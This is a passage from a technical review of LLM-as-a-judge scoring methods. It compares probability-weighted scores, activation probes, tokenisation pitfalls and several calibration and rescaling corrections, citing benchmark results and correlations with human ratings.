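*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares three ways of getting a score from inside the model without sampling. One is the weighted score on a ten-point scale. Another is the probability that the model's next word is "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good.

The third method trains a *linear probe*, a small classifier, on the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model uses to compute its next token. From pairs of better and worse answers, the probe learns the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two. The method therefore doesn't depend on the model turning its assessment into a suitable number.

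The table gives average accuracy on ten collections of answer pairs, with ties between printed scores broken at random. It also gives the rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's ranking of 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The probes were trained on answer pairs annotated by GPT-4. Only the three smaller judges have probes, because extracting the activations takes a lot of compute.

| Judge model | Accuracy, printed | Accuracy, weighted | Accuracy, "yes" | Accuracy, probe | Ranking, printed | Ranking, weighted | Ranking, "yes" | Ranking, probe |
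|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.25 | – | −0.05 | 0.36 |

Weighted scores did best for Selene and Llama and tied with the probe on accuracy for Phi-4. They failed for Qwen3 and Prometheus. Prometheus didn't follow the prompts that asked for only a number or only "yes" or "no", presumably because it was trained to write feedback first.

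The probes recovered useful scores from both of these models. Qwen3's weighted scores ranked answers slightly worse than chance, but its probe had the best ranking correlation of any method applied to a 14-billion-parameter judge. The model evidently contained information about quality that the probabilities of its number tokens didn't reflect.

Probes have their own weaknesses. Qwen3's probe did better than its printed scores on JudgeBench (0.90 against 0.61) but worse on UltraFeedback (0.68 against 0.79). Results also varied considerably between training runs. A second set of probes, trained on pairs of answers with one from a strong model and one from a weak model, ranked answers less well (0.37 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Phi-4), perhaps because such a probe can learn to recognise the strong models' style. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial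 models.

Weighting helped mostly in comparing answers. On a ten-point scale, weighted scores correlated with ratings from people or GPT-4 about as well as printed ones did (0.59 and 0.59 for Phi-4, 0.60 and 0.61 for Llama, 0.64 and 0.63 for Selene). This would make sense if ten levels already capture nearly all of a judge's assessment and the extra detail mainly breaks ties. The probability of "yes" correlated less well, at 0.52 or 0.53 for the same three judges, because most of its values are close to 0 or 1.

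### TrustJudge

A judge that scores answer A above answer B may still pick B when it compares the two directly. *TrustJudge*, presented at ICLR 2026, measures how often this happens. Its conflict rate counts every pair in which the scores and the direct comparison disagree, including pairs where the scores tie but the comparison has a winner. The test set has about 10,800 pairs of answers to chatbot questions.

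The remedy is to ask the model for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5, average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and convert the result back to the original scale. It also rescales the probabilities of the score tokens to add up to 1. The G-EVAL formula doesn't do this, so if 5% of the probability goes to words instead of scores, a 4.10 becomes a 3.90, a drop that may have nothing to do with the text.

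| Judge model | Conflicts, printed 1–5 score | Conflicts, G-EVAL weighting | Conflicts, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from using any kind of weighting, and TrustJudge's additions account for between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. In a separate test of the components, moving to the 100-point scale helped three of four judges but raised conflicts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 17.1% to 17.9%.

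Some of the reduction would also happen even if the model's judgment didn't improve. Suppose 12% of pairs have tied scores but a clear winner in the comparison. Breaking those ties by coin toss would remove half of these conflicts, or six percentage points, though it would add some among pairs that tie in both the scores and the comparison. A fairer test would leave out ties and report how often the lower-scored answer wins.

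Accuracy improved less clearly than consistency. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o's TrustJudge score was closer to a human-checked reference than its printed score was in 50.3% of cases, about what chance would produce. For the smallest Llama, the figure was 45.4%. On the 100-point scale, it was 55.6% for GPT-4o and 54.7% for the smallest Llama.

*TrustJudge* also tests using the scores to choose training data. Models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and GPT-4o then compared their replies to 805 questions with a reference model's. Choosing the pairs by weighted 100-point scores instead of printed five-point scores raised the win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for a Llama model and from 15.1% to 18.8% for a Qwen model. Adjusted for reply length, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 points. (The paper's text gives Llama's gain as 16.21 points, but that is the gain over the model before this training.)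 The scale and the weighting changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

The weighted average doesn't preserve the full entropy of the judge's assessment, although the paper says it does, because different distributions can have the same average. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the scores 3, 4 and 5 average to 4.0, and so do probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, although the second assessment is much less certain.

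The printed formula also seems to contain an error. It applies the softmax to the probabilities themselves, so if a judge put all its probability on 90 out of 100, the formula would give a score of about 51. Applying the softmax to the logarithms of the probabilities would give the ordinary weighted average, which the experiments probably used.

### Asking the model for its probabilities

One could also ask the model how likely each score is. Thelwall and Yang compared this with reading the token probabilities. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts alone. The model used the four-level scale of the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research. The assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang correlated the model's scores with the average score for each author's department.

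In one version, Thelwall and Yang asked the model for the percentage chance of each level. An answer of 10%, 20%, 35% and 35% for levels 1 to 4 gives a weighted score of 2.95. In the other, they asked for a single level and weighted the levels by their token probabilities.

The stated percentages did much worse than an ordinary request for a score. The model favoured one set of round percentages, as it had favoured one score. In the health and life sciences, more than half of its replies gave the same table of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. That table implied that 40% of an article's ordinary ratings would be 3s, but over 90% were. Nearly every table also gave a 10% chance to the lowest level, which the model never awarded.

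The token probabilities predicted the model's actual scores much better, and scores weighted by these probabilities correlated best with the departmental averages in 24 of 34 fields, which together contained 98% of the articles. The improvement over ordinary prompts was small, but it came with a prompt that allowed only a very short reply. Without weighting, these short replies did worse than ones in which the model could discuss the article first.

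Token probabilities can also vary between identical requests. For one article, the model printed the same reply in four runs, but the probability of a 3 was 82% in two of them and 92% in the other two. Thelwall and Yang therefore recommend averaging the weighted scores from five requests.

### Nearly all the probability on one score

Weighting adds little when one score has nearly all the probability. In an example from Thelwall and Yang, the model assigned a probability of 99.7% to a score of 3, about 0.3% to a 2 and about 0.005% to a 4, so the weighted score was 2.997.

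Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, also found that most weighted scores were close to whole numbers when GPT-4o-mini rated 1,416 European companies' climate disclosures from 1 to 5. The weighting still helped to separate companies on a list of climate leaders from the rest. With the best possible pass mark, the share of leaders that passed exceeded the share of other companies by 39 percentage points with printed scores and 44 with weighted ones. Small decimal differences can put tied texts in a useful order, even if the scores still look like whole numbers in a histogram.

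*Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) proposes raising the temperature to 10 before taking the average, which spreads the probabilities out. For the article above, this would cut the weight of the 3 from 99.7% to 52% and give a score of 2.90. But the 4, which originally had a probability of about 5 in 100,000, would get a weight of 19%. A score computed this way depends heavily on tiny probabilities, and nobody knows how much of them comes from the text and how much from the model's bias toward certain numbers.

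### Reading the wrong token

The weighted score requires each score on the scale to be a single token. This fails for models that write one digit at a time if the scale includes a 10. If such a model gives a 9 a probability of 0.6 and a 10 a probability of 0.4, the weighted score should be 9.4. A program that uses only the first token finds a "9" and a "1", and calculates 5.8. For a better text, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the correct score rises to 9.7 but the program's score falls to 3.4.

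This could explain why Qwen3's weighted scores failed so badly in the comparison above. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, and the test used a ten-point scale, so the answers that most deserved a 10 may have received some of the lowest scores. That would also fit the negative ranking correlation. The Llama and Phi-4 tokenisers keep 10 in one piece, and the weighted scores from those judges didn't fail this way. The paper attributes the failure to poorly calibrated probabilities and doesn't report testing whether tokenisation caused it.

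On a 100-point scale, a first "1" can begin 1, 100 or any number from 10 to 19. The probability of 100 is the product of the probabilities of its three digits and the probability that the number ends there. A scale from 0 to 9, or one with letters, avoids this problem. Long scales are also harder to use with commercial models, because the provider may list only the most probable tokens. Thelwall and Yang could see five tokens, which is enough for a four-level scale but not for a 100-point one.

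A program can also read the probabilities at a point where the model isn't about to give a score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), using prompts that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 of 100 readers would answer it correctly. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question with a letter. The five numbers together typically had a probability below one in ten million, but rescaling them to add up to 1 still produced a normal-looking forecast. These forecasts did no better than chance at telling whether a reader would be right (AUROC 0.493). When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC rose to 0.615.

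G-EVAL's prompt has a related fault on small open models. It ends with "Coherence:" with no space after it, so the next token is often a space or a number with a space attached, rather than the bare score that the program looks for. Guo and colleagues ran the prompts for all four qualities on seven models with 1,600 summaries each. A bare score was not the most probable next token in any of the 44,800 cases.

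Adding a space before each permitted score is not enough. On all seven models, the five scores then began with the same space token, so a program reading only that token gave every summary the same score. Scoring the complete answer, space and digit, fixed this. It raised the correlation with human ratings in 19 of 28 combinations of model and quality and lowered it in 9. The original readings had correlations of up to 0.63 despite the fault, so a low probability for the score tokens is a warning but doesn't prove that the scores are useless.

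Reading the probability of "yes" can go wrong in the same way. The software library lm-polygraph asks a model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True". With three Qwen3 models on 500 trivia questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than guessing, because the models would have answered "(A" or "(B" instead. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.860. In the forecasting test, however, the same kind of rescaling hid the failure but did not fix it.

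A few quick checks catch most of these faults. One can add up the probabilities of all permitted scores, look at the most probable token, let the model continue freely for a few words, and confirm that no two scores start with the same token.

### Judges that reason first

Suppose a judge's reasoning leads to a 3 in 10% of runs, a 4 in 70% and a 5 in 20%, and the score token is practically certain once the reasoning is written. The weighted score from any single run is then almost the same as the printed score. Only an average over many runs gets close to 4.1, and the judge has to generate its reasoning again in each one.

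Written reasoning may therefore improve the score a model prints but harm one weighted by its probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges that used the average did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Chuang and colleagues found that the climate leaders' advantage over other companies fell from 44 to 39 points when the model had to explain its rating first. Explanations helped slightly when the model compared two companies directly.

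*TrustJudge* tests one reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its printed scores conflicted with its comparisons in 58.8% of pairs, twice the rate of the ordinary Llama, and probability weighting lowered this only to 49.3%. The paper suggests that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge. One small model is weak evidence about the much larger reasoning models now used as judges. Many providers of those larger models hide the token probabilities, so repeated sampling is often the only way to get a finer score.

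### What the decimals are worth

A weighted score still reflects any preference the model has for certain numbers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* illustrates the method with a judge that gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, for a weighted score of 34. That score is less precise than it looks because the model was choosing between two round numbers. If the model avoids 35 out of habit, the average can't show what score it would have given without that habit.

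The number prior can also shift the average. Suppose a judge with no preference among numbers would give a text a 3 or a 4 with equal probability, for a weighted score of 3.5. If the judge's prior makes a 4 four times as likely as a 3, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the score rises to 3.8. A better text, with an unbiased score of 3.9, rises to 3.97. The better text still scores higher, but both scores are inflated and the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to less than 0.2.

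Real models show this kind of pull. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 tend to give a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the 14-billion version moves towards 3, closer to the human ratings. A weighted score from the smaller models would therefore be pulled towards the middle of the scale, and calculating it to more decimal places would not correct this.

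Because weighted scores are continuous, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* suggests shifting and stretching them to fix crowding near the top of the scale. Stretching fixes the spread, but choosing how far to shift the scores requires human ratings. Thelwall and Yang found that GPT-4o-mini's scores covered a narrower range than the experts' and had a different average. They recommend using the scores to rank articles, not to estimate the scores an expert would give.

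A few hundred human ratings are enough to test whether the decimals in a particular judge's weighted scores track text quality. Among texts that got a printed 4, those with higher weighted scores should also have higher human ratings. If they don't, the scores can be rounded without losing useful information.

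## Correcting the preference for particular numbers

A judge's preference for certain numbers distorts even its probability-weighted scores, so several researchers have tried to remove the preference itself. Some methods change the probabilities of the number tokens, which usually requires access to those probabilities. Other methods adjust the finished scores, so they work with any judge.

### Raising the temperature

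A higher temperature moves probability from a text's most likely score to the others. Sato and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 with their four tuned models, on English-to-German translations and English grammar corrections, again averaging ten outputs per text. Higher temperatures lowered the kurtosis, especially for the models with the most concentrated scores. But the correlation with human ratings peaked close to the models' default temperatures, at 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three.

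Raising the temperature can't improve accuracy much because it uses no information about which numbers the model overuses. The two summaries in the earlier example had weighted scores of 4.10 and 3.85. At temperature 2 these become 4.11 and 3.85, so the gap between them stays almost the same, while the variance of a single sampled score roughly doubles. The histogram looks smoother, but most of the new variety is noise, and averaging it out takes about twice as many samples.

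### Reweighting sampled scores

Distribution calibration uses human ratings to decide which scores should count for more. The judge scores a text $n$ times, and the final score is a weighted average of these scores $y_i$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(y_i)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j q(y_j)/p(y_j)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is how often the model gives the score $y$ overall, and $q(y)$ is how often people give it. A score that the model gives twice as often as people do gets a weight of one half before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Sato and colleagues estimated $p$ from 1,000 outputs and $q$ from a smooth curve fitted to human ratings.

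| Texts and model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, Gemma | 128.17 | 47.93 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Translations, Mistral | 52.92 | 3.39 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Translations, Llama | 21.05 | 11.89 | 0.347 | 0.380 |
| Translations, Qwen | 4.21 | 2.70 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Grammar, Gemma | 1.03 | 2.09 | 0.428 | 0.430 |
| Grammar, Mistral | 8.49 | 0.11 | 0.250 | 0.297 |
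| Grammar, Llama | 3.51 | 0.99 | 0.180 | 0.021 |
| Grammar, Qwen | 2.20 | 8.16 | 0.369 | 0.353 |

Kurtosis fell in six of the eight cases, but the correlation rose in only four. Mistral's translation scores lost nearly all their excess kurtosis and a quarter of their correlation, and Llama's grammar scores became almost useless. Sato and colleagues conclude that calibration helps judges that were already fairly accurate and harms the others. This fits the translation results well but not the grammar corrections, where Qwen had the second-highest correlation and got worse, while Mistral had the second-lowest and improved.

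The formula has two weaknesses that could explain such erratic results. Reweighting changes nothing when all ten outputs for a text are 8, so the most concentrated scores go uncorrected. It can also give a rare score a very large weight. Suppose a judge gives an 8 in 90% of its outputs and a 3 in 1%, while people give an 8 to 30% of texts and a 3 to 5%. Each 8 then has a weight of 1/3 and each 3 a weight of 5. For a text with nine 8s and one 3, reweighting lowers the average from 7.5 to 4.9.

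Asato and colleagues also tested distribution calibration with different models and four other sets of texts. The calibration lowered the average rank correlation with human ratings on all four sets.

### Subtracting the number prior

Contextual calibration estimates a judge's preference for particular scores without any human ratings. The judge rates a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of a real text, and the probabilities it gives to the scores serve as a measure of its bias. For real texts, the method then lowers the probabilities of scores that were likely for the placeholder. However, a placeholder isn't neutral. A judge may be right to give an empty summary a 1, but the method would treat that rating as a bias towards 1.

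Asato and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for random numbers, the source of the number priors described earlier. Their correction adds a term to the logit $l(y)$ of each score $y$ before the softmax:

$$\tilde{P}(y) = \text{softmax}\big(l(y) + \lambda\,[\log U(y) - \log P(y)]\big)$$

$P(y)$ is the model's probability of giving $y$ as a random number, and $U(y)$ is the same for every score, 0.2 on a five-point scale. The term is negative for numbers the model gives more often than $U(y)$ and positive for those it gives less often. Asato and colleagues chose the strength $\lambda$ by trying values from 0.1 to 1.0 on between 208 and 1,500 human-rated texts per task, so the method still needs some human ratings.

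In the following example, the model strongly favours 4 as a random number.

| Score | Random-number probability | Correction term | Probability for the text | Corrected, λ = 0.5 | Corrected, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +1.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | +0.69 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.92 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.15 | +0.29 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
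| Weighted score | | | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.47 |

At full strength, the correction changes the most likely score from 4 to 3. This is an improvement only if the judge's preference for 4 when picking numbers at random also affects its ratings.

The next table shows average rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, for five open models. The models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the coherence of SummEval summaries, and how similar or how related in meaning two sentences were. All the methods used probability-weighted scores.

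| Task | Uncorrected | Distribution calibration | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 13.0 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Summaries | 34.4 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 61.9 | 61.0 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Sentence relatedness | 56.3 | 55.8 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

Describing the task before asking for random numbers helped on three of the four tasks. That version did best on summaries and sentence similarity, and contextual calibration did best on the other two. On helpfulness, the random-number correction gained only 1.4 points, or 0.8 with the task description, because it made the score of 3, which was already overused, more likely.

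Much of the improvement comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. On sentence similarity, its result rose from 7.5 to 47.0, while the average of the other four rose only from 75.5 to 77.6. On summaries, the other four average 43.0 with either contextual calibration or the task-specific random numbers, so the difference between the five-model averages of 36.8 and 38.0 comes entirely from Llama. The correction seems to help mainly models whose scores were nearly worthless without it.

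If a judge splits its probability between just two scores, say 3 and 4, the correction multiplies the odds of a 4 by the same factor for every text, so the weighted scores all move but stay in the same order. Only texts with noticeable probability on three or more scores can change places. Many judges put nearly all their probability on one or two scores, so this kind of correction will mostly shift their scores without ranking the texts any better.

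A shift can still be useful. On summaries, the average squared difference from the human ratings fell from 2.15 to 1.02 with the task-specific correction, a much larger improvement than in rank correlation.

The strength of the correction is hard to set. When Asato and colleagues allowed $\lambda$ to go up to 10, the average for summaries dropped from 38.0 to 31.4, below the uncorrected 34.4. The values that worked best on the 320 summaries used for tuning did badly on the rest, so it is safer to keep the correction weak.

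### Subtracting a smaller model

Small and large models from the same family often favour the same score. Fujinuma uses this in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Both models read the same prompt and text, and the judge prints the score with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{main}}(y) - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}}(y).$$

Suppose the main model assigns a probability of 0.45 to a score of 2 and 0.40 to a score of 3, while a smaller model from the same family assigns them 0.70 and 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of a 2 against a 3 fall from 1.13 to 0.93, and the judge outputs 3.

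Fujinuma tested the method by having judges rate the coherence of SummEval summaries on four ranges, each containing five whole numbers. A judge without number preferences would do equally well on all four. The table shows rank correlations between the judges' scores and the human ratings. The assistant model had 3 billion parameters for the two Qwen2.5 judges and 1 billion for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Range | Qwen 14B alone | Qwen 14B corrected | Qwen 7B alone | Qwen 7B corrected | Llama 8B alone | Llama 8B corrected |
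|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.245 | 0.332 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.355 | 0.364 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.349 | 0.357 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.330 | 0.352 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

(The paper's text gives Llama's improvement as 0.330 to 0.352, but those are the averages for Qwen 7B.)

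Almost all of Qwen 14B's gain came from the two ranges that nobody would normally choose. On the ordinary 1–5 scale, the correction added 0.002, and tuning had set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which practically switches the correction off. The uncorrected judge scored 0.468 on that scale, above the corrected average of 0.438, so for this model, choosing a familiar range helps more than the correction. Llama's results support the method better, since it gained 0.081 on the 1–5 scale.

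The method works only if the assistant model is bad at judging. The small Qwen model's scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings, and about 98% of its replies contained no usable number. Subtracting its probabilities therefore removed the preference for particular numbers that it shared with the main model, but hardly any information about the summaries. With the 7-billion-parameter model as the assistant, Qwen 14B's correlation on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.470 to 0.282. Fujinuma explains that a larger assistant penalises scores that the main model had got right.

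Results for other qualities were mixed. For relevance, the average rose from 0.438 to 0.464 for Qwen 14B but fell from 0.371 to 0.299 for Qwen 7B. On the 2–6 range, Qwen 7B fell from 0.398 to 0.134.

The judges in these tests of temperature, calibration, random numbers and contrastive decoding had at most 14 billion parameters. The preference for a score of 2 was weaker in larger Qwen models, so much larger judges may need less correction.

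### Rescaling finished scores

Rescaling replaces each score with another according to a fixed rule, which one fits on some texts that people have also scored. A mean offset adds the same amount to every score. To match the spread as well, one can use

$$g(x) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(x - \mu_m),$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are those of the model's. Quantile matching replaces a score with the human score at the same position in the ranking, so a score that 80% of texts don't exceed becomes the human score that 80% don't exceed.

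Any such rule replaces equal scores with the same number. In the following example, a judge gives 100 texts only 3s, 4s and 5s, with a mean of 4.05. People give the same texts ten 1s, fifteen 2s, thirty 3s, thirty 4s and fifteen 5s, with a mean of 3.25. Quantile matching needs a convention for tied texts, and the table shows the results of using the top or the middle of each tied group.

| Judge's score | Number of texts | Mean and spread matched | Quantiles, top of each group | Quantiles, middle of each group |
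|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 1.15 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 65 | 3.15 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.15 | 5 | 5 |
| New mean | | 3.25 | 3.90 | 3.10 |

Matching the mean and spread removes the leniency and compression but produces a score above the maximum of 5. None of the rules separates the 65 texts that tied on one score, whereas people gave no single score to more than 30 texts. Quantile matching can't reproduce the human distribution either, because the judge used only three distinct scores and people used five. It works best for judges whose scores are skewed but take many different values.

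*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 correction methods on five collections of texts, including SummEval, all scored on five-point scales. The judges ranged from GPT-5 and Kimi K3 to models of 20 and 30 billion parameters. On texts not used for fitting, quantile matching cut the median absolute error by 31% to 0.53 points, close to the best method's 0.52, and brought the score distribution 28% closer to the human one. The median rank correlation stayed at 0.494, because quantile matching can't reverse the order of any two texts.

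Rescaling can make a cheap judge's errors similar in size to an expensive one's. Subasic and colleagues found that, after correction, GPT-OSS-20B's average error was within 0.023 points of GPT-5's. But none of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own grading criteria. A single rule can't correct the scores of a judge that is lenient on one question and harsh on another.

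### The cost of matching the human spread

Scores can have exactly the human distribution and still be wrong for most texts. Once the means agree, the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference) is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2r\,\sigma_m\sigma_h},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones. If the spreads also match, this becomes $\sigma_h\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. At a correlation of 0.5 the error equals $\sigma_h$, which is the error one would make by giving every text the average human score. The error is smallest when the model's spread is only $r$ times the human spread, and it is then $\sigma_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or $0.87\sigma_h$ at the same correlation. The most accurate scores are therefore compressed, and stretching them to look human makes them less accurate.

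Sunkavalli's results on Portuguese essays closely match this arithmetic. With each correction fitted on 100 essays, the twelve judges' average error on the 1,000-point scale fell from 190.7 points to 160.4 with a mean offset, 154.2 with a linear rule and 177.5 with quantile matching. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' correlations with them average 0.515, so the formulas predict an error of 154 for the best linear rule and 177 for scores with the human spread. The formula thus predicts the poor result of quantile matching without the overfitting that Sunkavalli blames for it. Subasic and colleagues may have found quantile matching more accurate partly because they used absolute errors, which penalise large misses less than squared errors do.

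A few human scores are enough for most of the achievable improvement. A mean offset fitted on ten essays reduced the error to 167 points. The remaining error is disagreement about individual essays, which matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges failed many essays that had passing human scores, and these made up 56% of all essays. An offset fitted on 100 essays reduced these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

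A rescaling rule also stops being valid when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli suggests having the old and new versions score the same essays. In the study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 86%, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100.

The same conflict between accuracy and a human-looking distribution appears in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026). The judges rated recorded conversations between strangers from 0 to 10, and the participants' own survey answers served as the human scores. Züfle and colleagues measured how far the model's scores would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. Without correction, the distance was 0.70. Matching the mean and spread of the human scores on 32 random conversations reduced it to 0.51,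 while a line fitted to minimise squared errors raised it to 0.77. Stretching the judge's range to the lowest and highest human scores raised it further, to 1.11, presumably because this method depends on two extreme conversations.

Züfle and colleagues then applied the rules to 200 booking calls, most of them between a person and an AI system. Matching the mean and spread made the judges' distributions of overall scores about five times more similar. But always picking the shorter of two calls identified the more successful one 65% of the time, and most of the judges did no better.

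### Rubrics and combined judges

Separating tied texts correctly requires more information about them, which a detailed rubric can make the judge look for. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) turn a rubric into a fixed checklist with a description of each score level. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. The program then turns the marks into scores for several traits, fits a formula that predicts human scores from them, and matches the quantiles.

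The table shows the weighted kappa for GPT-4o-mini. This statistic measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. The results in the middle column are from applying the same fitting and quantile matching to an ordinary single score. Both corrections used 200 human-scored texts.

| Texts | Single score | Single score, corrected | Checklist, corrected |
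|---|---|---|---|
| American school essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| English learners' essays (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Descriptions of data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Correcting the single score helped in every case, but on the essays the checklist added a further gain about twice as large. The checklist can separate texts that a single score would tie, since three traits with five levels each allow 125 combinations. The comparison favours the checklist somewhat, because its formula is fitted to several numbers per text rather than one. Hong and colleagues also found exceptions on summaries, where two Llama judges did better with another checklist method that used no human scores.

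Rubrics matter most when they contain the right answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that on exam questions, small judges with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer, which an essay or a summary doesn't have. In one of the essay collections discussed earlier, a full rubric made Llama's scores more compressed on most qualities, so longer instructions don't reliably reduce compression. Explaining when to give the maximum score doesn't reliably help either, as GPT-5-mini's scores for chat answers showed.

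Combining several judges can also break ties, because different models often have different favourite scores. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) averages the judges' probabilities for each score, with weights that depend on the text. This raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the strongest single judge and improved it in 12 of 16 combinations of judges and data.

### Example texts and training on human scores

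People can also show a judge what each score means. The easiest way is to put a few human-scored texts in the prompt, although this can bias the judge towards the scores in those examples. A more thorough way is to train the judge on many human scores. Ordinary training treats scores as unrelated words, so when the human score is 5, it can penalise a prediction of 4 as much as a prediction of 1. *REAL* (2026) instead penalises the distance between the human score and the model's expected score, and also trains the reasoning that precedes the model's score.

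*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested both examples and training with three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. The judges rated answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. A spread ratio of 1 means the judge's scores vary as much as the human scores.

| Judge | Spread ratio | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.319 | 0.081 |
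| With scored examples in the prompt | 0.624 | 0.122 |
| Trained on human scores | 1.074 | 0.129 |
| Trained on human scores and preferences | 1.078 | 0.132 |
| Trained, with scored examples in the prompt | 0.633 | 0.184 |

Training removed the compression but barely improved the correlation. By the error formula above, ignoring leniency, the typical error would rise from 1.02 human standard deviations for the untrained judges to 1.37 for those trained on human scores, although a histogram of the scores would make it look as if the error had fallen. The highest correlation, 0.184, came from a trained judge that also saw examples, but only one model was tested this way.

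These answers are an especially hard case because even the untrained judges' scores were almost unrelated to the human ones. Training may do more where people agree on what makes a good answer. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared five untrained judges on questions about daily life. The judges' agreement with a single human rater was 88% of the agreement between two people on whether an answer met stated requirements, but only 58% on whether the language sounded acceptable. The judges' scores were too narrowly spread in both cases, at 0.69 and 0.73 of the human spread, so the spread did not show which scores to trust.
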